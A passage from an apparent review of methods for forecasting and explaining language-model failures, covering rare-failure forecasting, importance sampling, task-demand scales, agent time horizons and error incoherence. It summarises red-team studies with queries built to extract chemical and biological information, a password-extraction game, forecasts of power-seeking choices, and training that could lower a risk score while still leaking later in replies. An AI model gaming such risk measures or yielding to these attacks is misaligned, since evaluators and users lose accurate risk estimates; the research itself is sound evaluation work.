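| Basic Python (3% of use) | 45.0% | 44.7% | 44.0% | 47.1% |
| Data-science code (12%) | 49.3% | 48.3% | 49.0% | 42.0% |
| BoolQ (41%) | 90.0% | 88.3% | 89.0% | 90.9% |
| RACE-H (44%) | 84.0% | 85.9% | 82.0% | 55.2% |
| Success on the next task | 81% | 81% | 80% | 68% |
| Ten successes in a row | 12% | 12% | 10% | 2% |

GPT-4o comes last by a wide margin, so either one of the accuracies or the ranking must be wrong. GPT-4o's 55.2% is suspicious because the smaller GPT-4o-mini got 82% on the same questions. If the 55.2% is wrong, GPT-4o is also less sensitive to the mix of tasks than it seemed.

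HIP-LLM was not clearly more accurate than simpler methods. One simulation had a true success rate of 58.6% and used 100 to 1,000 tests of each kind, with the correct usage weights. HIP-LLM's central estimates ranged from 57.4% to 58.2%, while a plain Bayesian model that didn't pool evidence gave 57.8%. HIP-LLM's main benefit is showing how much a result depends on the prior and on the expected use.

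In another of the experiments, Sonnet 4.5 solved 47.1% of 257 Python tasks with one attempt at each and 49.4% with three. If each attempt had failed independently, three attempts would have solved about 85%. Most of the failures were therefore on tasks that the model fails every time, as with model A. A programmer who works mostly on such tasks will get far worse results than the average, and HIP-LLM's estimate won't reflect that unless someone has already put those tasks in a separate category.

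The method also requires every task to start in a fresh session, which rules out agents and long conversations. It has no special way to handle rare failures, so after 5,000 tests without a failure, anything it implies about a one-in-a-million failure comes from the prior.

### Extrapolating from near misses

A model that samples its words has some probability of failing on an input even if its reply in the test was fine. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these probabilities to forecast failures that never occurred in the test. For each input, they measure the probability p that the model's output shows the unwanted behaviour. For example, the airline might see its chatbot promise no forbidden refunds in 1,000 test messages, yet find that p was 0.06% for the riskiest message and much lower for most of the others.

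Jones and colleagues convert each probability into a risk score, using natural logarithms:

s = −log(−log p)

A higher score means a higher risk. They make the forecast in four steps.

1. Calculate the score for every test input.
2. Take the ten highest scores and estimate how rare each one is. With 1,000 inputs, about one in 1,000 reaches the highest score, one in 500 the second highest, and one in 100 the tenth.
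3. Plot the logarithm of this share, called the survival, against the score, and fit a straight line.
4. Extend the line to find the score that one input in 100,000 would reach.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. The highest of many random draws tends to follow one of three patterns, almost regardless of where the draws came from. In one of them, the Gumbel pattern, the logarithm of the survival falls in a nearly straight line at high values. Jones and colleagues give some reasons to expect this pattern for language models, but it is an assumption, which they check by experiment.

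Suppose the airline's line has a slope of −2. Going from one message in 1,000 to one in 100,000 lowers the logarithm of the survival by log 100, or about 4.61, so the score rises by 4.61/2, or about 2.30. The rest of the calculation is

s at one in 1,000 = −log(−log 0.0006) = −log 7.42 ≈ −2.00

s at one in 100,000 ≈ −2.00 + 2.30 = 0.30

p at one in 100,000 = exp(−exp(−0.30)) ≈ 0.48

| How rare the message is | Score | Probability of a false promise |
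|---|---|---|
| One in 1,000 | −2.00 | 0.06% |
| One in 10,000 | −0.85 | 9.6% |
| One in 100,000 | 0.30 | 48% |

The riskiest of 1,000 messages has less than a one-in-1,000 chance of producing a false promise, but the riskiest of 100,000 has nearly a 50% chance. If the line holds for all the riskiest messages, the airline should expect between three and four false promises in 100,000 messages. There is about a 96% chance that a test with one reply to each of 1,000 messages would produce no false promises.

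This forecast is far more precise than the 3/n bound, but it depends on a line fitted to ten points. The probability at one in 100,000 is 20% if the true slope is −3 and 71% if it is −1.5.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological subjects, designed to get another model to reveal harmful information. They scored the queries on several Claude models from 2024, then used small random samples to forecast the highest risk in much larger ones. When they forecast the risk for 90,000 queries from 900, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all their forecasts of the riskiest query, 72% were that close.

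A factor of ten is a wide tolerance, and the forecasts outside it were often much further off. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold. Even if the 72% of forecasts within the tolerance were all off by the full factor of ten, the rest must have been off by about 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. But most of the probabilities were tiny, so the average absolute error was less than two percentage points.

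A forecast that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high, because it may lead a developer to release an unsafe model. Fitting a line to the highest ten scores gave forecasts that were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one exact sentence, which is quick to calculate but misses replies that give the same information in other words. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled many replies to each query and counted those that contained a key term. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether the riskiest query would succeed more than half the time.

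They also forecast behaviour that doesn't involve an attacker. Developers usually give a model standing instructions, such as acting as a health assistant, and some instructions might make it more likely to choose actions that increase its power. Using multiple-choice questions and 100,000 sets of instructions, they forecast the highest probability of a bad choice with an average error of five percentage points. The average error was 14 points when no instructions in the test had pushed the probability above 50%, which is when a developer would most need a forecast.

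These forecasts covered at most 1,000 times as many inputs as the test. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend to billions of queries, but they couldn't check this because it would have meant generating that many.

### When forecasts are too low

In their experiments, Jones and colleagues drew the test inputs and the later inputs from the same pool. Even then, the riskiest inputs in use may be of a kind that the test happened to miss. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows mathematically how this and other problems contribute to the forecast error.

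Part of the forecast error is sampling noise. The highest score in a random sample of 1,000 inputs might really be a one-in-300 or one-in-5,000 score, but the method always treats it as about one in 1,000. This usually makes forecasts slightly too high. The noise follows the same distribution for every model, apart from its scale, and training cannot remove it.

The second part comes from curvature. If the highest scores don't follow a straight line, the forecast is wrong even when the sample is typical. It is too high if scores rise more slowly than the line as inputs get rarer, and too low if they rise faster.

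The third part, which comes from kinds of input missing from the test, always makes the forecast too low. Suppose that one message in 5,000 quotes an old version of the airline's bereavement policy, and that these messages are very likely to produce a false promise. A test of 1,000 messages has an 82% chance of containing none of them, but the airline should expect about 20 in 100,000 messages. In that case, the ten highest test scores would all come from ordinary messages, and a line through them could not be used to predict failures on messages that quote the old policy, even if it fit the scores perfectly.

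Schwarzer and Niekum also tested the method on real prompts from WildChat, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots. They chose prompts labeled toxic and scored each by the probability that the model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The eleven models they used came from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families and ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters (the internal numbers adjusted during training). The method's forecast of the highest risk was too low for all eleven.

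In their illustrated example, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 2,050 others, only about eight times as many. The forecast was too low by a factor of about 60 (1.8 orders of magnitude). They chose this example because its error was large, so it is not typical. An offensive first word is also a much narrower failure than harmful advice. Still, it is worrying that the forecasts were consistently too low, whereas Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too low only about a third of the time. This is possibly because a model wrote Jones and colleagues' queries from a single set of instructions for each subject, while people wrote the WildChat prompts for many different reasons. Real prompts may therefore include more kinds that are rare.

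A deployer cannot avoid the problem just by checking that the test inputs resemble real ones overall. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sets of inputs can have almost the same risk scores overall and still differ by any amount at the top. Their construction adds very risky inputs to the deployment set, at a rate of two for every N inputs. When N is a million, the two sets are practically indistinguishable by standard measures of overall difference, yet the riskiest input in a million will probably be one of those added. To rule out such a difference, the deployer needs evidence about the riskiest inputs.

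### Training a model to fail predictably

No method can forecast a model's scores on rare inputs from its scores on common ones if the common scores carry no information about the rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore suggest changing the model. They repeatedly split a large set of inputs at random into a small test set and a large deployment set, forecast the highest scores in the deployment set from those in the test set, and train the model to reduce the forecast error.

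This could make matters worse, because a model can become easier to forecast by becoming more dangerous. In one experiment, the model was instructed to keep a password secret and then given a range of user prompts meant to extract it. Training without safeguards reduced the average squared forecast error from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of a leak rose from about 11% to more than 50%. Schwarzer and Niekum address this mainly by blocking any part of a training update that would directly raise a risk score.

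With this safeguard, training reduced the squared error in the password game by a factor of about 60, or a little under eight for the error itself. The highest leak probability fell too. In a simple game where a program steers around traps, training reduced the squared error by a factor of 14. Ordinary training to play the game well reduced it by a factor of 15, so the forecasting objective added nothing there, although it did help more than ordinary training once Schwarzer and Niekum applied a further statistical correction to both.

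They also tried a gentler version, which changes the model as little as possible. It reduced the squared error by a factor of 4.4 in a harder version of the password game and 3.2 on the toxic WildChat prompts. Forecasts improved for 33 of 40 held-out sets of WildChat prompts. Their first attempts on the WildChat prompts used the stronger method and left the models unable to give normal replies.

Training against a risk score can also teach a model to lower the score without avoiding the failure. The password score covered only the first token of each reply, so the model could have learned to leak the password later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this by sampling 8,064 longer replies from a larger model. It leaked the password in 388 of them before training, including 170 where the password appeared only after the first token, and in none after training.

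I find these results promising, but they come from models of up to 8 billion parameters and mostly from artificial tasks. The training also needs a large set of inputs that includes the rare kinds. An airline that knew about customers quoting the old policy could include such inputs, but it could also test the model on them directly.

### Sampling rare outputs directly

Forecasts of this kind need a risk score for each input, which can take many samples to measure. If each reply to a message has a 0.06% chance of containing a false promise, the airline would have to sample nearly 17,000 replies to see about ten false promises. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of samples needed by using importance sampling, an established technique for estimating the probability of rare events.

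They alter a copy of the model so that it fails more often, sample replies from the copy, and correct for the alteration. Each failing reply counts in proportion to how likely the original model was to give it:

estimate = (1/k) Σ [P(reply) / Q(reply)] × h(reply)

Here k is the number of replies, P is the probability of a reply under the original model, Q is its probability under the altered copy, and h is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Suppose the original fails once in 10,000 replies, the copy fails half the time, and every failing reply is 5,000 times as likely from the copy. In 500 replies from the copy, about 250 will be failures, and each will count as 1/5,000. The estimate is then 250/5,000 ÷ 500, or one in 10,000. If the airline instead sampled 500 replies from the original, it would have a 95% chance of seeing no failures.

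In practice, the failing replies have different weights, and an unsuitable copy can give very noisy estimates. Angell and colleagues search for a copy that fails often but otherwise stays close to the original. They needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies than direct sampling to get matching estimates on a set of harmful requests and on questions that can lead a model to flatter the user or invent facts.

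Their results also show that checking one reply per request can miss many failures. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when they took only its most likely reply to each. When they sampled 10,000 replies per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

Small changes in wording also affected the risk. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to trick the target model. In one case, the most effective rewording raised the estimated probability of a harmful reply from about one in a million to 19%. An airline that measures a tiny risk for one message can't assume the same risk when another customer words the request differently.

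Angell and colleagues then used the risks of 30% of these rewordings to predict the highest risk among the other 70%, with good results. But they split the rewordings at random, so both groups probably contained versions of the same requests. Predicting the risk of entirely new requests would be harder.

The method requires access to the model's internal numbers, so a deployer who rents a model over the internet would normally have to rely on the developer to apply the method. It also needs a second model to judge which replies are failures, and that judge can make mistakes. It may miss failures that the altered copy rarely produces, and it does not find inputs that nobody thought to test.

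### How far the estimates reach

The table compares the methods with the requirements for a full theory of reliability.

| | HIP-LLM | Forecasts from the highest scores | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical prediction | Chance that the next n tasks all succeed | Highest risk, or chance of any failure, among many more inputs | Chance of failure on one chosen input |
| Links between failures | Assumes independent tasks | Assumes independently drawn inputs | Not covered |
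| Severity | Separate analysis for each level | Separate analysis for each level | Separate analysis for each level |
| Change to the model | Test again | Score the inputs again | Make a new copy and sample again |
| Where it can go wrong | Wrong usage weights, agents, long conversations | Curved tails, missing kinds of input | Unsuitable copy, mistaken judge |

Jones and colleagues' method comes closest to a theory. It makes numerical predictions about failures nobody has seen, and Schwarzer and Niekum were able to show where some of those predictions were wrong and explain when to expect such errors. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues did not compare their predicted runs of successes with actual runs, so they showed how to state a reliability claim but not that such claims are accurate.

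None of the methods can predict the effect of an update, although the airline could test each new version with the same messages. The four studies tested only models released in 2025 or earlier, so it is unclear how well the straight line fits newer ones.

The methods also don't help much with failures that come in groups, such as those caused by a faulty policy document. The airline would have to separately measure how failures are linked.

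These methods are most useful to deployers with a large, steady stream of similar inputs and a clear definition of failure. A company that sorts support messages could weight its test results by the mix of messages it received last month. If its messages don't change much, the airline could use the highest risk scores to estimate whether a false promise is likely within a year. Allowing a margin for forecasts that are too low would also be sensible.

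All of the methods rely on test inputs that represent actual use. None can estimate the risk from a kind of input that nobody sampled, unless that kind behaves like the sampled ones. Jones and colleagues suggest applying their method to live traffic, so that a deployer can watch the highest risk score and revise the forecast as new inputs arrive. This would help the airline if customers gradually began to quote the old policy, but it would help less if the airline changed its policy overnight, because the first customers to ask about the new rules would get their answers before the forecast included any messages like theirs.

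## Predicting which tasks and answers will fail

The airline can use a failure rate to estimate how many false promises to expect in 100,000 messages, but not which customers will receive them. To send risky messages to a clerk and let the chatbot answer the rest, it needs a prediction for each message, called an instance-level prediction. Researchers have tried to make such predictions from the demands of the task, the time a person would need to do it, the model's own uncertainty, and people's expectations of the model. But some failures are random, so no method can predict when they will happen.

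### What a task demands

Zhou and colleagues (preprint, March 2025; *Nature*, April 2026) first score each question on 18 kinds of demand, using rubrics they wrote. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover knowledge of broad fields such as the natural sciences. The other two are atypicality, which is how unusual the question is, and volume, which reflects how long a competent person would need to answer it. A nineteenth score measures how hard the answer is to guess.

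Each rubric runs from 0 to 5 or more and gives three example questions for each level. As a rule of thumb, one person in 10 could answer a question at level 2, one in 100 at level 3, and one in 10,000 at level 5, though nobody has yet checked these proportions on people. In one puzzle, Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away, and the reader has to say where Sally will look for it. This puzzle may be level 4 for understanding other minds but level 0 for working with numbers.

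GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. To check its ratings, five people rated a sample of 900 questions and settled their disagreements by discussion. GPT-4o's agreement with them averaged 0.86 on an index where anything above 0.7 counts as good. But all five had co-written the paper, so they already knew what the rubrics were meant to measure.

The ratings make it possible to measure a model's ability on each scale.

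1. Choose one demand, such as knowledge of natural sciences, and group the questions by level.
2. In each group, keep only the questions whose other demands are no higher than that level, so that a failure is less likely to have another cause.
3. Calculate the model's success rate at each level and fit an S-shaped (logistic) curve, which falls as the demand rises.
4. Find the level at which the curve crosses 50%. This is the model's ability.

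Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, had an ability of 4.3 on natural sciences and got 62% of the selected questions right. Zhou and colleagues point out that repeating the level-5 questions 500 times would lower this average to below 40% but leave the ability at 4.3. The hospital's 97%, by contrast, depended on how many of its questions were about children.

The scales can also explain scores that seem to conflict. A small DeepSeek model got 90.5% on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K and 13.3% on another, OlymMATH Hard. Its abilities in quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning were all between 4.2 and 4.5. A typical GSM8K question demands 2, 1 and 0 respectively on these scales, while OlymMATH Hard questions demand around 4 and sometimes 5.

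To predict single answers, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate random forest for each of 15 models. Each forest averages the results of many decision trees to estimate, from a question's 19 numbers, the probability that the model will answer correctly. They compared these forests with two "black-box" predictors that work directly from the question's wording. One was a random forest that used word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent words' meanings), and the other was a small Llama model they trained for this task.

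The table gives each predictor's AUROC, which is the chance that it rates a random success as more likely to succeed than a random failure. Guessing scores 0.5. The numbers in brackets are calibration errors, the average gap between predicted and actual success rates. All figures are averages that give more weight to the more accurate models.

| Questions to predict | Demand scales | Trained Llama | Word embeddings |
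|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 (0.01) | 0.84 (0.04) | 0.81 (0.03) |
| New tasks | 0.81 (0.02) | 0.79 (0.08) | 0.74 (0.05) |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 (0.04) | Much larger fall | Much larger fall |

On familiar tasks, the trained Llama discriminated as well as the demand scales, but the scales were better calibrated. Training their predictor took 4 seconds on a laptop chip, compared with 300 hours on a specialised processor for Llama. The scales discriminated better only on less familiar questions, where a deployer most needs a prediction.

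Suppose a model fails on 100 of 1,000 tasks, and the deployer can pay a person to do the 200 that a predictor rates riskiest. If the predictor's scores for successes and failures follow bell curves of equal width, those 200 will include about 64 of the failures at an AUROC of 0.84, leaving a failure rate of about 4.5% on the other 800. At an AUROC of 0.75, the 200 will include about 50 failures, and the failure rate on the rest will be about 6.3%. Choosing 200 tasks at random would catch about 20 failures. The predictor is therefore useful, but a deployer who can accept a failure rate of at most 2% still needs another check.

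The fall to 0.75 on new benchmarks varied by model. According to Zhou and colleagues, the AUROC fell by 0.05 to 0.11 for reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering, and by 0.01 to 0.06 for the others. They think the benchmarks covered too few combinations of demands and had too few very hard questions to challenge the best models. If so, more varied questions might restore the AUROC, but the researchers haven't tested this.

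They also left out tasks that need long answers or have several valid ones. A conversation about a refund has both features, so the airline can't assume that the results apply to its chatbot. Each predictor also covers only one model, so a new version has to answer the questions again before anyone can predict its failures, although the questions don't need to be rated again.

Even so, demand scales offer a partial solution to the reference-class problem. Durán and Formanek left open what makes two situations similar. Under the scales, two questions are similar if they make similar demands, and tests on new benchmarks can show whether that definition works. A pharmacist would have separated the questions about children's doses by subject. The scales might also pick out questions about adults that are difficult for the same reason, such as missing information that the model has to notice.

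### How long a task takes

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, provides a candidate for the fatigue curve needed for long agent jobs. It times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has a model attempt the same tasks. It fits a logistic curve to the model's success rate against the logarithm of the human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours, however long the model itself takes.

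This is much like an ability curve for a single demand. The volume scale also uses the logarithm of the time a person would need to complete a task, so METR in effect predicts failures from volume alone.

The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed an even simpler model. He suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task, much as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task of length t is

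S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Every other horizon then follows from h. For an 80% success rate,

t = h × log₂(1/0.8) ≈ 0.32h

The half-life model's prediction was too optimistic for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025. On METR's original tasks, its 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, so the half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes. METR's estimate was 27 minutes. A team that relied on the half-life model would have expected a 94% success rate on 27-minute tasks but gotten about 80%.

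In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, to METR's data:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

When k is 1, this is the half-life model. When k is below 1, the risk of failure per minute falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model, usually about 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. A more flexible curve always fits at least as well, so the better fit alone was weak evidence, but Ord found the consistency across models persuasive.

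A mixture of easy and hard tasks can make an agent's overall risk of failure per minute fall as attempts go on, even if the agent doesn't become more careful. Suppose that, at every task length, the agent has a half-life of ten hours on 70% of tasks and 20 minutes on the other 30%. The risk per minute is constant within each group. But most attempts at the hard tasks fail early, so nearly all the attempts that last an hour are on easy tasks, and the overall risk falls.

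The next table compares this mixture with the half-life model and a Weibull curve with k = 0.6. The mixture's proportions and half-lives are chosen to match Opus 4.5's two horizons.

| Length of task for a person | Half-life model | Weibull curve | Mixture of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 94% | 85% | 80% |
| 93 minutes | 80% | 70% | 64% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 hours | 24% | 34% | 35% |
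| 20 hours | 6% | 20% | 18% |

The Weibull curve and the mixture are hard to distinguish using success rates, but they lead to different decisions. If the mixture is right, the team should find out what the hard 30% of tasks have in common and stop giving them to the agent. Success on 93-minute tasks would then rise from 64% to about 90%. If the risk instead falls during each task, for instance because the early steps are the hardest, there may be no separate group of hard tasks to remove.

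Neither curve fully explains Opus 4.5. A k of 0.6 would give it an 80% horizon of about 44 minutes, but METR's figure is 27 minutes, which would require a k of about 0.48. Ord had expected an unusually low k for this model, but the estimated k was close to that of other agents. He finds this puzzling and suggests that the data for any one model may be too noisy.

The uncertainty is far greater at the high success rates that many deployers need. Hamilton found that METR's logistic curve fitted slightly better than the Weibull, but the Weibull's 99% horizon was a 15-second task, compared with a five-minute task for the logistic curve. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull but thinks the data are insufficient to determine which is right.

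Horizons have since become much longer. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), using a revised set of tasks, put Claude Opus 4.5 at 5 hours 20 minutes. In March, METR corrected its method and cut the figures for recent models by up to 20%. It later estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR warns that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Too few tasks are long enough to make the most capable agents fail, so the curve for those agents now lacks its upper end.

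### The model's own uncertainty

A model's own uncertainty might also predict its failures. A deployer can ask the model how confident it is, look at the probabilities of its tokens, or ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree.

A model's stated confidence is itself an output, so it can vary between runs. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked Claude Sonnet 4 and two OpenAI models, o3-mini and o4-mini, to give a probability for each option in a multiple-choice question instead of committing to one answer. The probabilities still varied between runs, and this variation caused a larger share of the error on questions that needed longer reasoning. A nurse who asks about a difficult case only once might see 90% confidence in an answer that would get 40% on another run.

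Token probabilities have a different problem, which is that one answer can have many wordings. If a model divides its probability between "5 ml", "5 millilitres" and "one teaspoon", each looks unlikely even though all three are the same dose. Semantic entropy, which became widely known through a paper in *Nature* in 2024, deals with this by grouping answers that have the same meaning. If pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, then

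H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Suppose the nurse's question produces ten answers, each worded differently. If all ten mean 5 ml, there is one group and H is 0. If six mean 5 ml, three mean 10 ml and one means 50 ml, H is about 0.90. A method that treated every wording as a separate answer would give 2.30 in both cases, so it could not distinguish agreement from disagreement.

Semantic entropy detects only disagreement between a model's answers, though. If the model has learned the wrong dose and gives it ten times out of ten, H is 0 and the answer looks safe. It can detect many of model B's failures, which vary from run to run, but none of model A's. Adding other models may not help, because they often share mistakes.

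Zhou and colleagues count semantic entropy among the methods that require access to a model's internal probabilities, many of which they say take a lot of computation. Simpler versions can count answers using only the text, but they still need several answers to each question. Zhou and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that models' own uncertainty estimates are no better than outside predictors like theirs. An outside predictor can also work before the model does anything, which is useful when the model takes actions, because an airline can't ask an agent to issue the same refund ten times to see whether it is consistent.

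One of the 18 demand scales measures how much a question depends on recognising the limits of one's knowledge. The 15 models generally succeeded on questions at levels 1 and 2 of this scale and failed at level 5, with little difference between models. This suggests that models do worst on the questions that most require them to recognise what they don't know, although it doesn't test their confidence directly.

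Another approach measures uncertainty in the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Highfield (2026), in *How Science Works*, describes one such method by Wouter Edeling and Peter Coveney, Highfield's past co-author. Edeling and Coveney had previously studied CovidSim, a simulation that influenced British lockdown policy, by running it thousands of times with different plausible inputs. Only 19 of the inputs had much influence, and three explained between half and two-thirds of the variation in predicted deaths.

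A language model has billions of weights, and most have no individual meaning that would suggest a plausible range of values. The new method estimates how uncertainty in the weights affects some of a network's predictions without first identifying the most important weights. Highfield says the method has not yet been shown to detect false statements by a chatbot.

### What people expect

Most users predict failures without any of these methods. A manager who sees a model solve a difficult tax problem will probably trust it to add up a column of figures, because a person who could solve the problem could also add the figures.

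Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan studied this kind of inference in *Do Large Language Models Perform as Expected?* (2024). They showed people how a person or a model had answered one question, then asked how likely the same person or model was to answer another correctly. People's judgements were consistent enough for software to predict them. But when mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models could do worse than less capable ones on the questions people chose to give them, because their successes had led people to trust them on questions they would get wrong.

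Also in 2024, Lexin Zhou, who later led the work on demand scales, and another group of colleagues reported in *Nature* that models made more mistakes on questions that people found harder, but that users couldn't assume the answers to even the easiest questions would be right. Both studies used older models. Newer ones make fewer of these mistakes, but the mismatch hasn't disappeared. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a post by one of Zhou's co-authors on the demand scales work, notes that systems which handle advanced mathematics may still struggle to play a long game such as Pokémon.

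The demand scales suggest some reasons why people misjudge models. One is volume. Ten simple additions require no more mathematical skill than one, but a model that gets each right 99% of the time has only about a 90% chance of getting all ten right. Another is atypicality. GPT-4o got 98.3% of a set of SAT questions right, and Zhou and colleagues think such high scores are partly due to similar questions in the training data. Someone who judges the model by that score may expect too much of it on an unfamiliar question.

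A benchmark's name can mislead people too. MedCalcBench is supposed to test medical calculations, but the ratings suggest that it mainly tests whether a model can find the relevant details in a long patient record. A hospital that used it to choose a model for calculating doses could pick one that finds those details but calculates badly.

Predictions from the demand scales were also more accurate than predictions from the type of task, so "it's good at medicine" is too coarse a summary. Even Zhou and colleagues were surprised that reasoning models did much better than others on questions about what people believe and intend, though they had only about 300 such questions.

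Human judgement is still of some use. The scales reflect how many people could answer a question, and models' success rates fall as the demands rise. People seem to go wrong mainly when they generalise from one impressive answer or overlook a demand, such as volume, that hardly affects humans.

### The limit set by randomness

No one could predict from the task alone whether Model B would fail, because it has an 80% chance of success on every task. Comparing several of B's answers can reveal some of its mistakes, but only after it has made them. Real models' failures are therefore harder to predict in advance the more those models resemble B.

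Hägele and colleagues studied this by dividing a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is how much its answers differ from that average. They define "error-incoherence" as the share of the total error that comes from variance. For a task that the model gets right with probability p, the squared-error version of the calculation is

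error = 1 − p

bias² = (1 − p)²

variance = p(1 − p)

variance share = p(1 − p)/(1 − p) = p

Model B has a variance share of 80%. Model A's share is 0, because it fails the same twenty tasks every time. The two models have the same accuracy, so a high share does not mean a model is worse. The share can even rise as a model improves, going from 0 when it never solves a task to 50% when it solves the task half the time.

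Hägele and colleagues tested Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, with at least 30 attempts at each question. The questions came from two multiple-choice benchmarks, a set of real software problems and a set of questions about AI safety. When they sorted the questions by how long the models reasoned, the share of error due to variance rose with reasoning length. For software problems, it rose with the number of actions the models took.

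Questions that take longer are usually harder, so difficulty could explain the pattern. To separate length from difficulty, Hägele and colleagues compared attempts at the same question, splitting them at the median length. The longer half had a clearly higher variance share, although accuracy was similar in both halves. This is better evidence that length itself is connected with randomness, but it doesn't show that length causes it. A model may reason for longer on runs where its reasoning has already become confused.

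Larger models were not consistently less random. In the Qwen3 family, the variance share fell with model size on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest was noisy. Larger models made fewer mistakes overall, but their remaining mistakes on hard questions were no easier to predict, and perhaps harder.

Some of the measured variance may be predictable to a deployer. For the multiple-choice benchmarks, Hägele and colleagues put ten different sets of worked examples before each question and ran each set three times. If one set reliably causes a failure, a deployer could find that set and avoid it.

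Critics have mostly objected to what the paper infers about dangerous AI. In a summary on Anthropic's blog, Hägele and colleagues wrote that incoherence, rather than the systematic pursuit of wrong goals, increasingly dominates failures. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* calls the technical definition of incoherence "uninteresting" and argues that the paper and blog post confuse it with the ordinary meaning. A model that pursued a harmful goal by a different route each time could have a high variance share without being incoherent in the ordinary sense. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments show only an association between longer reasoning and incoherence, which is not enough to establish the paper's conclusion.

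Someone who is apparently one of the paper's authors replied under the first of these posts, agreeing that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment. The current version of the paper uses "error-incoherence" where the conference abstract used "incoherence". These criticisms matter less for reliability, because a deployer can use the variance share to estimate how many failures will repeat without deciding what that share implies about a model's goals.

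Randomness in a model's answers limits even a perfect predictor. Suppose a model succeeds 95% of the time on half of its tasks and 65% of the time on the rest. A forecaster who knew which tasks were which would still have an AUROC of only about 0.73, mainly because most attempts at the riskier tasks succeed. The 0.75 that the demand scales achieved on new benchmarks could therefore be close to the best possible result or far below it. Running each question repeatedly would help to show which. Zhou and colleagues add that mistakes in the answer keys and in automated marking limit their scores.

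Deployers can reduce some of the randomness by combining answers. Hägele and colleagues took 320 answers from o4-mini to each question of one benchmark and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in proportion to group size, while the bias stayed the same. Averaging therefore makes a model more like A, with fewer and more predictable failures. But the researchers note that this is impractical for most agents, because actions in the world often can't be undone and tried again.

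If an airline's agent wrongly issues refunds on 2% of requests, at random, the airline can use that rate to plan. With 10,000 requests a month, it should expect about 200 wrong refunds, usually between 170 and 230. It can set aside money for them and employ enough clerks to correct them afterwards. Because the errors are random, the clerks would have to check all 10,000 requests to stop them in advance.

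## Explaining failures from training and internal mechanism

Knowing why a model fails might help predict failures on kinds of input that nobody thought to test. If an airline knew what leads its chatbot to invent refund rules, it could identify new kinds of message likely to cause the same error before a customer sent one. Researchers have looked for explanations in the statistics of learning, models' tendency to favor text that is common in their training data, the calculations inside a model, and the training process as a whole. So far, these explanations have been more useful for identifying risky kinds of question than for predicting how often a deployed model will fail or which answers will be wrong.

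### False statements as a classification problem

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to imitate a very large body of text. In post-training, developers adjust this "base model" to make it more helpful and accurate. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that pretraining would lead to false statements even if every sentence in the training text were true. ("Hallucination" is the usual word for a plausible falsehood from a model.)

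Their argument compares writing valid statements with judging whether a given statement is valid. Writing is at least as hard, because anyone with a model that writes well can also use it as a judge. The judge accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. Kalai and colleagues imagine testing this judge on a mixture of valid statements and randomly chosen errors, half of each, and prove that

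error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration, the difference between how often the model's statements clear the threshold and how often statements from the training text do.

Suppose someone's birthday never appears in the training text, and the model always answers with a date. It has no reason to prefer one date, so it gives each a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364, and every date falls just short of it. The judge therefore rejects all the errors, correctly, and all the valid statements, incorrectly. Its misjudgement rate is 50%. Nothing clears the threshold, so δ is 0, and

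error rate ≥ 2 × 0.5 − 1/364 − 0 ≈ 99.7%

The actual error rate is 364/365, which is also about 99.7%.

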